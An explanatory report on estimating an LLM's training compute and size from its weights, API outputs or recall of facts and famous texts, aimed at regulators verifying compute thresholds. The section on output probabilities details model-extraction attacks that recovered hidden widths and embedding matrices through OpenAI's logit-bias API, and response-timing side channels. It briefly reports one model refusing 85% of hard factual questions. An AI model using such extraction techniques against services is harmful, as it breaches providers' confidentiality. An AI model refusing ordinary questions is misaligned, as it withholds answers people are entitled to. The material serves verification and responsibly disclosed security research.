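# Inferring a model's training compute, data and procedure from its finished weights

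## What a verifier wants to know and what it can see

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it with an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts text well. The finished model is a file holding those numbers. Laws in Europe and California, and several draft treaties, impose duties or bans based on how much arithmetic the training takes. Regulators normally learn this amount from the developer. Researchers have begun to ask how much an outsider could work out from the finished model alone, including the amount of arithmetic, how much text the training used, up to what date, and whether it used another model's outputs.

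The outsider, or verifier, might be a regulator, a treaty inspectorate or a rival government. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues write that a developer can fail to comply by reporting too low a figure for training compute or by leaving a model undeclared. To detect low figures, they suggest calculating the total once from the hardware and once from the size of the model and its data, then comparing the results. They acknowledge that this comparison would not catch fraud. Both calculations rely on information that the developer supplies.

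The usual proposal for detecting undeclared models is to look for the chips used to train them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that this search is the first part of enforcement to fail as the permitted amount of computation shrinks, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. None of the paper's categories of proposed measures includes examining a finished model, although a released model can be examined wherever it was trained.

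### Weights, tokens and the stages of training

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters, and the parameter count is how many there are. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities, and uses them to pick the next token.

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of a large corpus, and each wrong prediction leads to a small correction of the weights. Everything after that is post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring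 behaviour more likely. A developer may also use distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any point during training.

Models also differ in what share of their weights they use to process each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to only a few of them. The weights used for a given token are called the active parameters. *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (DatologyAI Team, 2026) reports that one such model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights, of which 13 billion are active.

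### The standard count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. The usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. The forward pass, which turns input into predictions, takes about 2, because the model multiplies an incoming number by the weight and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, takes about 4, because every layer requires two computations as large as its forward pass, one for the correction to its own weights and one for the error signal for the layer beneath.

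The formula is accurate when its inputs are right, although it ignores the part of the arithmetic that grows with the length of text a model reads at once. Erben and colleagues checked it on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They also compared it with the hardware calculation, which multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. Across 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

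Each input to the formula is easy to get wrong. The parameter count should include only active parameters. For Trinity Large, which was pretrained on 17 trillion tokens, using total parameters gives 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times the correct figure of 1.3 × 10^24. The token count should be the number of tokens processed, including repeated passes over the same text. The European Commission (2025), which adopted the formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the example of an unnamed model trained for 164 passes over a corpus of only 61 billion tokens, so the token count in the formula is about 10 trillion. A verifier who knew exactly which texts were in the corpus would still not know how many tokens were processed.

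A model's size alone is also a poor guide to its training compute. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because it was trained on eleven times as many tokens.

The formula also leaves out whole categories of work. In RL, the model must generate outputs before it can learn from them, and generating a token takes about one forward pass, or 2 operations per active parameter. If the developer trains once on every token sampled, sampling adds a third to the formula's figure, but it can add far more. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP of search, which the formula omits, while training on that move took about 10^11.

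Synthetic data, text that a model writes for use in training, raises the same difficulty. DatologyAI's 20-trillion-token corpus includes more than 8 trillion such tokens. The company reports 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP for a model of 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of the corpus. That is exactly what the formula gives for training, so it excludes the compute used to write the synthetic tokens. The omission is larger when the developer discards some of the generated text. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, using a generator as large as the model in training, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every token kept, over three times what the formula counts for training on it.

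Failed runs and preliminary experiments are missing too, and people disagree over whether to count them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) starts from the principle of counting all of a project's costs. The European Commission leaves out failed experiments, the training of a distillation teacher and the training of models that only score outputs, but it counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples. Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models. One model can therefore have several correct values of "training compute", so a verifier has to know which definition the relevant rule uses.

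### The thresholds

The amount of training compute matters because of compute thresholds, the levels above which a law or agreement applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, as consolidated in July 2026 on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The presumption brings extra duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, arguing that the current one covers too many older models. The European Commission's guidelines, which its *General FAQ* describes as not legally binding, use a much lower threshold of 10^23 to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

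California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and RL.

Proposed treaties set lower thresholds. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Post-training is capped at 10^23, and any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training. They present these numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other proposals from 10^21 to 10^25 and notes a dispute over whether post-training should count towards a threshold.

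The verifier's task depends on where the compute limit is set. Trinity Large, at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, would be over the MIRI limit and well under the European one. The separate ceiling on post-training would also require a verifier to divide a model's training into stages and estimate the compute used in each. This division used to matter little. Erben and colleagues put the supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B at about 1% of its pretraining compute, but they report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the budget for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

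### Four kinds of access

What a verifier can infer about a model's training depends on what it can access. Some developers publish their models' weights. Others sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs, sometimes with the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens. If a developer uses a model only internally, the verifier may have only a few published samples.

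| Access | What the verifier can do | Questions it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Count the parameters, run the model on any input, examine the numbers and compare them with other models' | Exact size; number of training tokens; order and size of training stages; all the questions below |
| API with probabilities | Send any input and read the probabilities of possible next tokens | The model's internal width; whether it saw a given text in training; likeness to a suspected teacher |
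| API with text only | Send any input and read the reply | Rough size, from the facts it recalls; training compute, from benchmark scores; end date of the data; behaviour typical of RL or distillation |
| Published outputs | Read replies to other people's prompts, with any published scores and prices | Weaker versions of the questions for a text-only API |

A verifier with the weights can count the parameters and see from the architecture how many are active, so the number of training tokens is the hard part of the formula to estimate. With only API access, the verifier has to estimate both the active parameters and the tokens, and the errors multiply. Error is usually measured as fold error, the factor by which an estimate misses the true value. If the parameter estimate is within 2x and the token estimate within 3x, their product can still be off by 6x. The verifier also can't be fully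 sure what it is testing through an API, because a provider can place hidden instructions, filters or several different models behind one product name.

### What no test can recover

A verifier cannot infer some facts about a model's history, whatever access it has. A quantity is identifiable under a given kind of access if any two histories that differ in that quantity produce models that some test can tell apart. Training compute, as European guidance counts it, is not identifiable.

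Suppose two developers start from the same checkpoint. One generates 10,000 synthetic solutions to mathematics problems and fine-tunes on all of them. The other generates the same 10,000 plus 90,000 more, discards the extra ones, and fine-tunes on the same 10,000 in the same order with the same random settings. The two finished models have identical weights. Under the European Commission's rule, the second developer's synthetic data counts as ten times as much compute, but no examination of either model could reveal the difference. Failed runs also leave no trace in the finished weights. The Commission faced a related problem with public synthetic data, which it exempted from the count because "it may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data".

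A verifier can identify other facts with one kind of access but not with another. For example, a developer can reorder a layer's internal units and rearrange the connecting weights to match. This function-preserving transformation changes the weight file but none of the model's outputs, so a verifier needs access to the weights, not just the API, to tell the two versions apart.

Most quantities lie between these cases and can be recovered only with assumptions about how developers normally behave. A verifier who knows a model's size might assume a typical number of training tokens per parameter, but this ratio varies widely in the Commission's examples, from about 870 for a model of 3.8 billion parameters to 60,000 for one of 600 million. A developer with something to hide can also deliberately depart from normal practice.

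### Estimates, lower bounds and signatures

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, sorts its estimates of training compute into three grades, with 90% confidence intervals of 3x, 10x and 31x in either direction. Its estimate for GPT-4, which is based on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, is in the widest grade. The Commission expects a developer's own estimate to be accurate to within 30%. The margin of error matters most near a threshold. An estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP with a 10x margin runs from 2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26, which includes both the European and Californian thresholds.

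A verifier can show that a model crossed a threshold by finding a lower bound above it, even if that bound is far below the true value. Nearly everything the standard formula leaves out would raise the total, so a safe minimum for active parameters and tokens gives a safe minimum for compute. Showing that a developer stayed below the threshold would take an upper bound, and a verifier cannot get one from a finished model for any count that includes discarded work.

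A signature is a measurable feature of weights or outputs that is more common after one kind of training than after others. Finding one changes the odds that a model was trained that way but doesn't measure any quantity. Its usefulness depends on how often the feature appears in models trained in other ways and on how likely the suspected training was to begin with. If a feature appears in 80% of distilled models and 10% of the rest, finding it multiplies the odds of distillation by eight. If one model in 21 is distilled, the odds rise from 1 to 20 to 8 to 20, so a model with the feature is still more likely not to be distilled.

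## Reading a hidden model's width from its output probabilities

The probabilities that some APIs return can reveal a model's width, one of the factors that determine its active parameter count. Width, or hidden size, is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token as it passes through the layers, usually a few thousand in a large model. Security researchers developed the calculation as an attack on companies that keep their architectures secret, but a verifier could also use it to measure width.

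### Why the width leaks

A language model's last step is a matrix multiplication. The layers turn the prompt into a final vector of h numbers, where h is the width. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding matrix, which has one row of h numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and gets one logit per token:

logits = embedding matrix × final vector.

The vocabulary is much larger than the width, h. Meta's first LLaMA models had 32,000 tokens and widths from 4,096 to 8,192. Each output is a list of 32,000 logits that depends on only a few thousand numbers, so every list the model can produce lies in a space of h dimensions.

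Take a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, and a width of 2. Its embedding matrix has the rows A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (1, 1), D = (2, −1) and E = (−1, 1). Three prompts might give these logits:

| Prompt | Final vector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | −1 |

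The logits for prompt 3 are the sum of the logits for prompts 1 and 2, because (4, 3) is the sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Any other final vector would also be a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), since a plane has only two independent directions. A verifier can detect this without seeing the matrix or the final vectors by treating each row of logits as a vector and computing the singular values, which measure how far the rows spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Here they are 12.6, 3.4 and 0. Two are above zero, so the width is 2, and there would still be only two above zero after a hundred more prompts.

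For a real model, the verifier collects more than h outputs and looks for where the singular values drop. Computers round numbers, so the values after the drop are tiny instead of zero. APIs return probabilities, not logits. The logarithm of a probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every token after a given prompt, so subtracting each row's average from that row removes the constant.

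Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested the method on six open models and came within 1 of the true width on five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, whose width is 768, they got 757 because the model's final vectors span only 757 directions at its normal numerical precision. The number of large singular values can be smaller than the width but not larger, as long as the provider returns honest and accurate probabilities.

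### The 2024 extractions

No commercial API returned all the logits. In early 2024 OpenAI's API gave log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens to steer the output. A large enough bias brought any token into the top five, and Carlini and colleagues could subtract the bias because they knew its value. They repeated this across the vocabulary to reconstruct the full list of logits for a prompt. With OpenAI's permission, they did this on five of its models.

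| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers also recovered the whole embedding matrices of ada and babbage, up to an unknown linear transformation, for $4 and $12 respectively.

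Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same leak independently. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the singular values fall between positions 4,600 and 4,650. But they estimated the width at 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only add dimensions. About 500 corrupted outputs would account for the difference. The guess is reasonable, but it rests partly on convention, and it can't be checked against the widths OpenAI kept private.

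Finlayson and colleagues also used the space of possible outputs to identify models. An output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. A verifier could use this to check which model an API is serving. If the outputs change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or fine-tuned only part of the model. If the space matches a published model's, the provider is almost certainly serving that model or a close derivative. A missing match is weak evidence against this, since slight fine-tuning can remove the match.

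### How providers restricted their APIs

Carlini's group told the affected companies before publishing. According to the group's web page, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Google changed its API first and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reported in the thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that after that date, logit bias still affected which token came out but no longer changed the reported probabilities. Researchers could no longer use it to raise an unlikely token and read off its value.

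Extraction takes more queries when an API separates logit bias from output probabilities, but it is still possible. Carlini and colleagues showed that bias alone is enough in principle, because a researcher can adjust it until the emitted token changes. Their best bias-only method needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when probabilities were also available. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs from an API without logit bias.

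A provider could also add noise to the logits to hide the drop, though this lowers the quality of the outputs. Storing the weights in fewer bits, as many providers do to save memory, doesn't add enough noise to hide it. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same width for Llama-7B at 16, 8 and 4 bits. They also made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide by adding extra directions to its last layer and feeding them random numbers. This would mislead a competitor but would not help a developer who wanted a model to look small.

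### Working from one probability at a time

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most commercial providers showed only the log probability of the emitted token and offered no logit bias. The paper's method, NightVision, works under those limits.

The table is hard to fill in because each call reveals only one entry, the probability of the token that came out, and different prompts tend to produce different tokens. Computing the singular values requires a table without gaps. NightVision therefore uses meaningless prompts, which lead the model to spread its probability over much of the vocabulary. It samples each prompt many times, then discards prompts and tokens until every remaining token has appeared after every remaining prompt. Ellis and colleagues call these tokens the common set. In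 the toy example, four tokens that each appeared after all three prompts would be enough to show that the width is 2. The common set has to be larger than the width, so for a real model it needs thousands of tokens.

The result is also harder to read because the singular values decline smoothly with NightVision, whereas those of a full table drop sharply at the width. An algorithm has to pick the point where the curve bends most. Rounding makes the width even harder to identify. Ellis and colleagues ran their models in bfloat16, a number format with about three decimal digits of precision. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, inferred from returned probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 use this format for logits, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a more precise one.

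Ellis and colleagues evaluated NightVision on 32 open models that they ran themselves, with 135 million to 30 billion parameters and widths from 576 to 4,096. The width estimates were off by 23% on average, and by 9% for mixture-of-experts models. They were exact for 4 models and within 10% for 12. The largest errors, on dense models from the Llama, Granite and Qwen families, ran from 49% to 64%. When an estimate is 64% too low, the true width is 2.8 times the estimate. Too little sampling may have caused the worst errors. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a width of 4,096, the algorithm was still searching between 1,655 and 3,077 when the sampling budget ran out.

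That budget was about 800 billion tokens per model. Across the models where NightVision got within 30% of the true width, it used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method would have. The median requirement was about 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens, and the cost rises somewhat faster than the width. A government might pay that for one suspicious model, though not for every model on the market. The researchers didn't test it on a commercial service.

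### Depth from response times

NightVision gets the number of layers, or depth, from how long a model takes to respond. In each layer the model compares every token of the prompt with the tokens before it, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length. When the prompt is long and the reply is a single token, these comparisons take most of the time:

response time ≈ β × layers × width × (prompt length)² + α.

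The constants α and β reflect the hardware and software. Ellis and colleagues fit them by timing models of known depth and width. They then time the target model at many prompt lengths, substitute the estimated width and solve for the number of layers.

To get from there to a parameter count, they assume the model is built like Llama 3 8B:

parameters ≈ 2 × vocabulary × width + 13 × layers × width².

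The first term counts the embedding matrix and a second table of the same size, which the model uses to read tokens in. Of the 13, 2.5 comes from the attention matrices, which compare tokens, and 10.5 from the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 128,256 tokens, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives 8.03 billion parameters, which is correct.

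Errors in width partly cancel out in the parameter count. The timing measurement fixes the product of depth and width, so halving the width estimate doubles the depth estimate. The main term of the formula multiplies depth by width squared, so if the width estimate is half the true value, the parameter count is about half the true value, not a quarter.

When Ellis and colleagues supplied the true width, their average error on models above 3 billion parameters was around 53% for both depth and parameter count. An estimate with a 53% error is off by a factor of 1.5 if it is too high and 2.1 if it is too low, which is useful to a verifier who starts with no idea of the size. Parameter counts were off by 14% for Qwen2.5-7B and 30% for Qwen3-8B, but errors often exceeded 100% for models under 3 billion parameters. With NightVision's own width estimates and the full budget, the average errors on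 larger models were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

Those figures come from tests on hardware the researchers controlled. When they calibrated on one type of Nvidia chip and tested on another, the average error stayed near 50%. A commercial provider may split a model over many chips, process several customers' requests together and change its software without notice. Even in these tests, the Qwen3.5 models, which replace some attention with an operation that takes less compute, needed different constants from the others. Ellis and colleagues say their timing estimates remain untested on deployed mixture-of-experts systems and in varied serving environments.

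### Why width does not fix size

Even an exact width doesn't determine the parameter count, because developers also choose the depth, the size of the feed-forward blocks and the number of experts. Finlayson and colleagues inferred that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters because most known models with a width of 4,096 have about that many. They noted that the total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model. The five models below, from Ellis and colleagues' test set, all have a width of 2,048 but differ in parameter count.

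| Model | Layers | Feed-forward size | Experts (total / active) | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 8,192 | none | 1.48 billion | 1.48 billion |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 6,144 | none | 1.72 billion | 1.72 billion |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 11,008 | none | 3.09 billion | 3.09 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 1,024 per expert | 64 / 8 | 6.92 billion | 1.28 billion |
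| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 768 per expert | 128 / 8 | 30.5 billion | 3.4 billion |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has 18 times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B but only twice as many active ones. The eight experts it uses for each token have a combined size of 6,144, the same as the smaller model's feed-forward block. With Qwen3-30B-A3B's correct width and depth, the formula above gives 3.2 billion parameters, which is close to the active count but only about a ninth of the total.

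Among these models, width narrows the range of active parameter counts fairly well. Every 2,048-wide model that Ellis and colleagues list has between 1.2 and 3.4 billion active parameters. A model with 3.4 billion would need about 490 trillion pretraining tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, nearly 30 times what Trinity Large used. A reliable width reading of 2,048 would therefore make it unlikely that pretraining reached the threshold. Estimating the total parameter count requires other evidence, such as how many obscure facts the model can recall.

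## Estimating parameter count from memorised facts, text and price

The number of obscure facts a model can recall is evidence of its total size. Nobody can work out the founding year of a small museum by reasoning, so a model that gives the right year has probably stored it. Storing each fact takes some minimum number of bits, and each weight can hold only a few bits, so the number of such facts a model recalls puts a lower bound on its number of weights.

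*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how many parameters a memorised fact takes up. Specifying a founding year from about 500 plausible years takes about 9 bits. Experiments Li cites found that language models store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, storing one founding year takes four or five parameters.

Taken literally, this bound is too weak to be useful, because the answers to 1,400 such questions would fit in about 6,300 parameters. The questions are informative only as a sample. A model that knows half of them probably knows about half of all equally obscure facts, of which there are a great many. Nobody has counted those facts, so a verifier can't calculate a size from the capacity argument and has to compare the hidden model with models of known size. The resulting estimate depends on the hidden model resembling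 the others, and it can be too high as well as too low.

### How well the premises hold

Li tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions. Extended reasoning before the answer did little to make up for facts a model had not memorised. Across 30 models tested with and without it, reasoning raised the score by 2.3 percentage points on average and gave no benefit on the most obscure questions.

Newer models don't seem to store facts more compactly than older ones. One published estimate is that the model size needed for a given score on many benchmarks halves every 3.5 months. If factual recall had followed that trend, recall scores at a fixed model size would have risen by 1.29 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, those scores rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A verifier can therefore estimate a new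 model's size by comparing its recall with that of older models.

A model with a search tool can answer questions about facts it hasn't stored, so its answers would no longer indicate its size. An API customer can't always see whether the provider runs a search in the background. Li's evidence against hidden searches is indirect. No model answered more than about 28% of the most obscure questions, although public databases hold the answers.

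Refusals make a model look smaller than it is. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on Li's questions, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. On one of the harder groups of questions, the older model declined to answer 15% of the time and the newer one 85%. Li's conversion from scores to sizes implies that the newer model is about 22 times smaller. The newer model probably still holds many of the facts, though Li could not confirm this from its answers.

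Training data that leave out the facts have the same effect. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which researchers trained models on anonymised text. On LAMA, a set of factual questions, an ordinary model of 3 billion parameters scored 40.3%, while the same design trained on anonymised text scored 3.8%. An ordinary model of 135 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the size, scored 12.5%. A developer could train any model this way, but it would be worse at answering questions unaided.

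Very long training can instead push the estimate too high. A small model that sees a rare fact many times is more likely to retain it, and Li's conversion does not account for how many tokens the developer trained on. It overestimates the sizes of Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, two of Meta's open models, by a factor of 3.5 to 4.2. Long training may explain part of this error, though Li did not test that. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, cites the step from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B as a case where a developer increased training compute without increasing model size.

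### Turning a score into a size

Li's test has seven tiers of 200 questions each. Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, and tier 3 includes one about the year Hunan Normal University was founded. Tier 7 includes one about which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. A model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know, so Li took the hard ones from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists. For a question about a scientist, the model being tested must name the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

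Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six reference models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question is in tier 4, for example, if the fourth model answered it correctly and the third did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly. This sorting inflates the reference models' own scores, so Li excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from the size estimates.

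In the revised version of the paper, a model's score is simply the share of questions it answers correctly, averaged over the seven tiers, with half credit for some partial answers about scientists. A refusal and a wrong answer both count as zero. Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of 93 open models of known size:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points. To estimate the size of a hidden model, Li solves the equation for the parameter count:

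parameters in billions = 10^((score − 0.242) / 0.159).

A score of 40% corresponds to about 10 billion parameters, 56% to 100 billion and 72% to 1 trillion. A one-point difference changes the estimate by about 16%.

The line has an R² of 0.910, meaning it accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. This is less impressive than it sounds because the models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and many quantities related to size would separate the smallest from the largest. The errors on individual models are more informative. Li removed one model at a time, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the missing model's size. The median fold error was 1.48x, with 72% of the estimates within 2x and 86% within 3x. The 90% prediction interval extends 3.2x in either direction.

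Estimates for the largest closed models are less certain than that. Only a few of the 93 models have a trillion parameters or more, and the largest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion, so any estimate above that size is an extrapolation. Li also left out open models that refused to answer unusually often or whose post-training had damaged their recall. The measured errors therefore don't cover such models, and a verifier can't be sure that a closed model has neither problem.

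### The replication and the revision

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters. Two outside researchers reran Li's published code and found that the figure depended on a scoring rule that the paper had described wrongly.

In that version a wrong answer lost a point, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative average on a hard tier. According to the paper, negative averages counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero. Small models guess wrongly more often than large ones, so this raised their scores and flattened the line. Each extra point of score then corresponded to a larger increase in estimated size, which inflated the estimates for the highest-scoring models.

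The researchers also flagged 131 questions, about 9% of the set, as ambiguous or wrong. Many were about scientists who share their names with others. One was about the highest peak in Bangladesh, where newer surveys had changed the answer. After they removed the floor and these questions, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. The prediction interval widened from 3.0x to 5.7x in either direction, giving a range of about 260 billion to 8.3 trillion.

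The correction isn't clearly right either. Removing the floor lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815, so the corrected line fits models of known size less well overall. It did better for Kimi K2.5, an open model with about 1 trillion parameters, giving an estimate of 680 billion compared with 3.1 trillion from the original method. The researchers presented their 1.5 trillion figure to show how unreliable the method was, not as a confident estimate.

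Li accepted the criticism and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. Li then listed estimates for GPT-5.5 under ten combinations of scoring rule and calibration set, ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li conceded that giving a single number was unjustified and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

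The revision drops the penalty for wrong answers, which makes flooring irrelevant, and removes 89 faulty questions. Li also reports how the estimate for GPT-5.5 depends on the scoring rule:

| Points for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores set to zero | R² | 90% interval, either way | GPT-5.5 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | makes no difference | 0.910 | 3.2x | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.5 | yes | 0.935 | 2.7x | 4.6 trillion |
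| −0.5 | no | 0.905 | 3.3x | 2.2 trillion |
| −1 | yes | 0.934 | 2.7x | 4.9 trillion |
| −1 | no | 0.830 | 5.4x | 1.5 trillion |

The first four rows fit the open models about equally well, but their estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by more than 2x. A good fit on models of known size therefore isn't enough to choose a scoring rule for a model of unknown size. Li chose no penalty because it leaves nothing to tune, although a small penalty fits slightly better. This choice favours models that guess over models that refuse. Raising the penalty from zero to two points nearly triples the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion, and cuts the one for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

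The choice of calibration models also seems to affect the estimate. With no penalty, Li's reply to the critics put GPT-5.5 at 7.6 trillion parameters, using 89 open models, and the revision puts it at 4.7 trillion, using 93. According to Li, removing faulty questions moved individual estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop probably comes from the change in calibration models.

Several of Li's findings held up in the replication. Recall still rose with size. There was still no improvement over time at a fixed size when the critics controlled for developer and model family, left out the reference models, and scored with and without the floor. The critics also considered memorisation a sound basis for measuring size. The specific multi-trillion figures did not hold up, and the revision reports bands instead, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5.

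### Lower bounds from famous books

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measures how well a model remembers texts found in almost every developer's training data, instead of testing its knowledge of obscure facts. The test uses 37 texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model receives a fragment of 4 to 24 words and must give the next word. Larger models do this more accurately.

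For each text and each of six fragment lengths, Nikolić samples 100 positions and asks for the next word with five differently worded prompts. The model gets credit if any of the five answers is right. Nikolić also tests the model on four obscure recent texts and subtracts its accuracy on them, to separate memory from general skill at predicting English. The 123,000 prompts per model give 444 accuracy figures, half with the subtraction and half without.

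Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the weighted average of the 444 figures that best separates the models. Nikolić fitted a curve from this average to the sizes of 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The fit had an R² of 0.95, and when Nikolić held out one model at a time, every prediction was within a factor of two of the model's actual size. Nikolić halves the estimate to get a lower bound.

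A second test compares two models directly, using the difference between their average accuracies on each text. If neither model had an advantage, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore flips the signs of the 37 differences in many combinations and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one. If that is rare enough, the more accurate model is judged to be larger. Among the 342 ordered pairs of dense models, about 91% of these judgements were right, and the test detected 87% of the true size differences. If a hidden model is judged larger than a dense model of known size, that size is a lower bound for the hidden model. Nikolić reports the higher of the two tests' bounds.

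The method assumes that developers' training data contain the famous texts in similar amounts. Nikolić couldn't inspect the data, but checked whether models agreed on which texts were easiest to predict. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.91 on the famous texts and 0.43 on the obscure ones. This is good evidence of shared exposure, although models may also agree because some texts are inherently easier to predict.

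On 16 open mixture-of-experts models, the bound never exceeded the true total size. It was 86% of the true size for WizardLM-2 8x22B but only 11% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro (111 billion parameters against a true size of a trillion). The direct comparison also can't give a bound above 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest dense model in the set.

These bounds are too loose to support some of the conclusions that Nikolić draws from them. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a lower bound of 111 billion parameters, which Nikolić takes as a sign that OpenAI stopped increasing the size of its models. But models with 150 billion, 600 billion and 1 trillion parameters could also share that bound. Li's band for GPT-4.1 starts at 677 billion, six times higher, which is consistent with Nikolić's lower bound.

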